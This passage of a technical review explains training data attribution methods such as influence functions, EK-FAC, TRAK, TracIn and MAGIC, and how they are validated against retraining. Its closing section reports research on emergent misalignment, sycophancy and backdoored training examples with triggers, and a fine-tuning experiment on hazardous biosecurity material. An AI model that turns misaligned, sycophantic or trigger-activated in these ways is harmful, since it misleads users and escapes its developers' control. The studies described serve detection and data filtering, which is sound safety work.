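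Koh and Liang tested the estimates in a more realistic case, logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They avoided writing out the Hessian, H, which has p² entries for a model with p parameters. Instead, for each test example, they calculated the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient through a series of less demanding steps, then combined it with the gradient of every training example.

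### What changes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the resulting mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts again from the initial parameters, while the estimate describes a move away from the trained ones. A network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
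- **Damping.** The Hessian of a network may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a small number λ to its diagonal, which has the effect of penalising large moves.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.
- **Linearisation.** The estimate assumes that the parameters keep moving at the same rate as the weight of the example falls to zero.
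- **Solving.** The product with H⁻¹ is itself an approximation.

If a model's training is unfinished, removing an example and then training to the end mixes the effect of the removal with that of the extra training. Suppose θ is being fitted to the mean of 2, 4 and 9, but training stopped early, at θ = 4. Finishing the training on all three numbers would raise θ to 5, a change of +1. If we remove the 9 first, θ falls to 3 instead, a change of −1. That −1 is the sum of +1 from the extra training and −2 from the removal.

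Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. For nearly all the neural networks, linearisation and solving contributed much less than the other three. They conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which is what parameters θ would minimise

D(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ denotes the parameters when training stopped, and D measures how much the new model's predictions on the training data differ from the old ones. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises moving the parameters. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function.

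For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.81 to 0.99 when the actual changes came from solving this modified problem, but −0.55 to 0.45 when they came from retraining from the initial parameters. The experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so noise from retraining may explain some of the poor match.

Retraining can change everything the model learned, while the modified problem keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were. Someone looking for mislabelled examples can probably use either, as Bae and colleagues argue. But an applicant who asks whether a bank's model would have accepted her if it had been trained without certain data is asking about retraining.

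### Approximating the curvature

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the modified question from Bae and colleagues and uses the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, a simplified version that never has negative curvature but still needs further approximation.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces 10¹² entries to 2 million. EK-FAC also corrects the scale of the result. Both assume that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. TrackStar compresses the gradients, then estimates the curvature from correlations between them.

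In controlled tests, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that more accurate curvature estimates gave better predictions of the effect of retraining, and that EK-FAC did better than K-FAC. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction when they used influence estimates to search for relevant training sentences.

TRAK also compresses gradients by projecting them randomly onto fewer dimensions. It then treats the model as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. A tester can average the scores over several trained models to estimate what the training procedure does on average. This requires computing k(N + n) gradients for k models, N training examples and n test examples.

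### Following the training run

Other methods look at how the model reached its final parameters. TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradients of the training and test examples and weights the product by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the score as the sum of these weighted products. The paper also describes LESS, a variant for choosing fine-tuning data that compares only gradient directions so that long answers don't dominate.

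We can see what such a sum leaves out by calculating the mean in two training steps. We start at θ = 0 and subtract half of the average gradient at each step. With all three numbers, θ moves to 2.5 and then to 3.75. If we give the 9 a weight of zero, θ moves to 1 and then to 1.67, so removing the 9 changes the final θ by −2.08.

The 9 pushed θ up by 1.5 in the first step and by 1.08 in the second. Applied to θ instead of a test loss, TracIn's method adds these and estimates that removing the 9 would lower θ by 2.58. But the second step also moved θ halfway towards 5, which halved the effect of the first push. Accounting for this gives a total of 0.75 + 1.08 = 1.83. The remaining error is due to linearisation. With further training, TracIn's sum would grow by about 0.67 at every step, although the actual effect of removal settles at −2.

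*MAGIC* tracks how each example's effect on the model carries through later training steps. It works backwards from the test loss through every step to calculate how the loss depends on the weight given to each example. This gives the exact derivative for one training run with all its random choices fixed. The technique comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which also used such derivatives to select training data for models of up to 2 billion parameters. SOURCE approximates the effect with less computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating gradients and curvature as constant within each.

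For each output the tester wants to explain, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises with the number of images, so they are faster when there are many.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the rest, but then the method can't account for the data used in those first steps.

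| Method | Change it estimates | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | A local adjustment to the trained model | One or two passes over the data to fit the curvature, plus a gradient for every example | Ignores links between layers |
| TRAK | The average effect over training runs | Gradients from several models | Treats the model as linear |
| TracIn | The direct effects of an example at saved checkpoints | Gradients at each checkpoint | Ignores how later steps change those effects |
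| SOURCE | A small reweighting, carried through training in segments | Curvature at several checkpoints | Treats each segment as constant |
| MAGIC | A small reweighting in one particular run | 3 to 5 times training, per output | Needs smooth training and loses accuracy for large removals |

SOURCE and MAGIC need access to the training process. When a developer publishes only the final model, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a tester can apply them only to fine-tuning that she does herself. Methods that use only the final model can also run out of memory. In tests reported in *dattri-LLM* (2026), one implementation of EK-FAC needed more than the 183 GB available on a single processor for a 7-billion-parameter model, although another fitted within that limit.

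### Checking estimates against retraining

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To calculate it, a tester takes four steps:

1. Choose many random groups of training examples, all of the same size, such as 1% of the data.
2. For each group, retrain the model without it and record the loss on a test example.
3. Predict the change in that loss by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in the group.
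4. Rank the groups by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

She then averages the correlation over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method ranked every group correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The score uses only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are the right size. If removing three groups raises the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a method predicts 1, 2 and 3, its LDS is 1. The estimates for the mean would also get a perfect score at any group size, even though they are too small. *MAGIC* reports that its predictions were close to the actual losses, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

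The table gives results from *MAGIC*, Quirke and colleagues, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). Parameter counts are in brackets where the sources give them.

| Source | Model and task | Method | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC*, 2025 | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| *MAGIC*, 2025 | Gemma (2 billion), instruction tuning, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.97 |
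| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-9 (10 million), CIFAR-10, 1% and 5% removed | MAGIC | 0.91, 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Language model (92 million), fine-tuned on short stories, 1% and 5% removed | MAGIC | 0.995, 0.996 |
| Quirke and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | MAGIC | 0.98 |
| | | SOURCE | 0.39 |
| | | EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| | | TrackStar | 0.18 |

On Gemma, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's lead is too large to be an accident, but these tests suit it well because they compare predictions with retraining under the same fixed random choices. MAGIC estimates the effect under those conditions, while TRAK estimates an average over runs. The language-model tests also covered only fine-tuning, with 2,048 training examples for the short stories. None of these results shows that anyone can predict the effect of removing a document from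 a large model's pretraining data.

When the random choices are not fixed, seed noise also limits the LDS. If it causes half of the variation between retrained models, an estimate of the average effect can score at most about 0.71 in expectation. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, compared several methods on a language model with 160 million parameters and could not distinguish any of their scores from a low limit set by noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects the score for training noise and the limited number of groups, and finds that this substantially reduces the computation needed for the check.

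Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many test examples. One backward pass through training can give the derivative of a weighted sum of test losses as easily as that of a single loss, so a few passes with well-chosen sums can estimate the influence on many test examples. For 500 examples from the short stories, 50 passes gave an LDS of 0.39, and 100 passes gave 0.55. Using 50 passes on individual examples and estimating the other 450 from those gave only 0.27. The weighted sums require far fewer passes than one per example, but the LDS drops sharply from 0.995.

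They also found that a method can estimate the influences accurately overall and still predict retraining poorly. On CIFAR-10 with 100 passes, their method for reconstructing the influences had a relative error of 0.16 and an LDS of 0.34, while their method for predicting retraining had an error of 0.78 and an LDS of 0.45. The overall error mostly reflects the few test examples with very large influences, while the LDS counts every test example equally.

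### Removing the top-ranked data

A random 1% of the data rarely contains much that matters to a particular output. People who use attribution usually want to remove the top-ranked examples, so a direct test is to remove those and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random.

Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered information about biological hazards out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of hazardous material, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers on a biosecurity test. When they retrained without the top-ranked 10% of tokens, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The ranking did find tokens that mattered, but the experiment again covered only fine-tuning.

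Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports that retraining to validate its attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Many researchers therefore check instead whether the top-ranked documents state the fact that the model produced, which takes less compute.

### Influence and text similarity

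On that test, which takes less compute, a simple search often does best. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) mixed 10 supporting examples for each fact with thousands of irrelevant ones. For a model with a billion parameters, BM25 found 78% of the supporting examples among its top 50 results. The best gradient-based method found 23%, and EK-FAC found 13%.

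Sindlinger and colleagues cite similar results for larger models. In one study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, EK-FAC placed documents that supported a fact among its top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

To find the reason, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from their documents. When they increased the number of documents teaching each fact from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

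Some of this failure comes from the choice of loss. If a model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. When the model gives 99% probability to the token that states the fact, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large, and the gradients of many unimportant tokens outweigh it. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with a simple gradient method, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%, while either change alone gave 30–35%. On an existing benchmark, switching to log-odds also improved results in retraining tests for all three methods they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

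BM25's success doesn't make it a better measure of influence, because the test measures how well a method finds documents that state the fact, and these tend to share names with the question. As with the two cat photos, a low influence score may be correct for one of 50 documents that teach the same fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that comes closer to the causal question. They trained pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, using all the data for the first model and removing every sentence with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, for the second. They kept test cases in which only the first model had learned the property, for example by preferring "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". For these cases, they knew that the removed sentences, as a group, had caused the difference between the two models.

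One study ranked about 5 million training sentences by influence and checked whether the removed ones came first. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property being tested, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the method. Ranking a sentence without the property highly isn't always a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier work in which models learned a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from related phrases after researchers had removed every instance of it.

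### Tracing unwanted behaviour

Word search is less useful when a behaviour shares no obvious words with the training examples that cause it. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks fine-tuning examples by their influence on traits such as sycophancy, then checks the ranking by removing examples from parts of it and retraining. It finds that within the same harmful category, some examples contribute more to the trait than others.

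To rank training examples by their effect on a behaviour such as emergent misalignment, a researcher needs a differentiable measure of the model's output. Quirke and colleagues describe a method in which a second language model scores how misaligned each of the model's answers is. The researcher then calculates which training examples made the high-scoring answers more likely. They report that filtering the data this way reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

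Which examples count as influential also depends on the measure. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work found that influence on the ordinary loss tends to pick out examples related to general concepts in the prompt. Measuring influence on the model's internal representation of the trait identified the relevant examples more directly.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the tokens responsible for emergent misalignment. They scored each token in the training answers by how much fine-tuning raised its probability. This score isn't an influence function, and by itself it doesn't show that a token caused anything. They then fine-tuned new models without the loss on the high-scoring tokens. Emergent misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while leaving out the loss on an equal number of random tokens didn't change it. In Llama, the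 important tokens seemed to have more to do with how confidently the bad advice was expressed than with medical vocabulary.

Simple baselines remain hard to beat in some of these tasks. Nautival tested gradient-based attribution for finding mislabelled examples and backdoors, which are training examples planted to make a model misbehave when the input contains a certain trigger. The method did no better than ranking examples by the size of their gradients or by how similarly the model represented them. The same study did reduce the overhead of attribution by recording gradients during training, which added 2.6% to the training time for a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters.

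A ranking may also apply only to the model it was computed for. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that attribution can identify the examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment, but that these examples differ between models. A developer who removes the worst examples for one model therefore can't assume the remaining data are safe for another.
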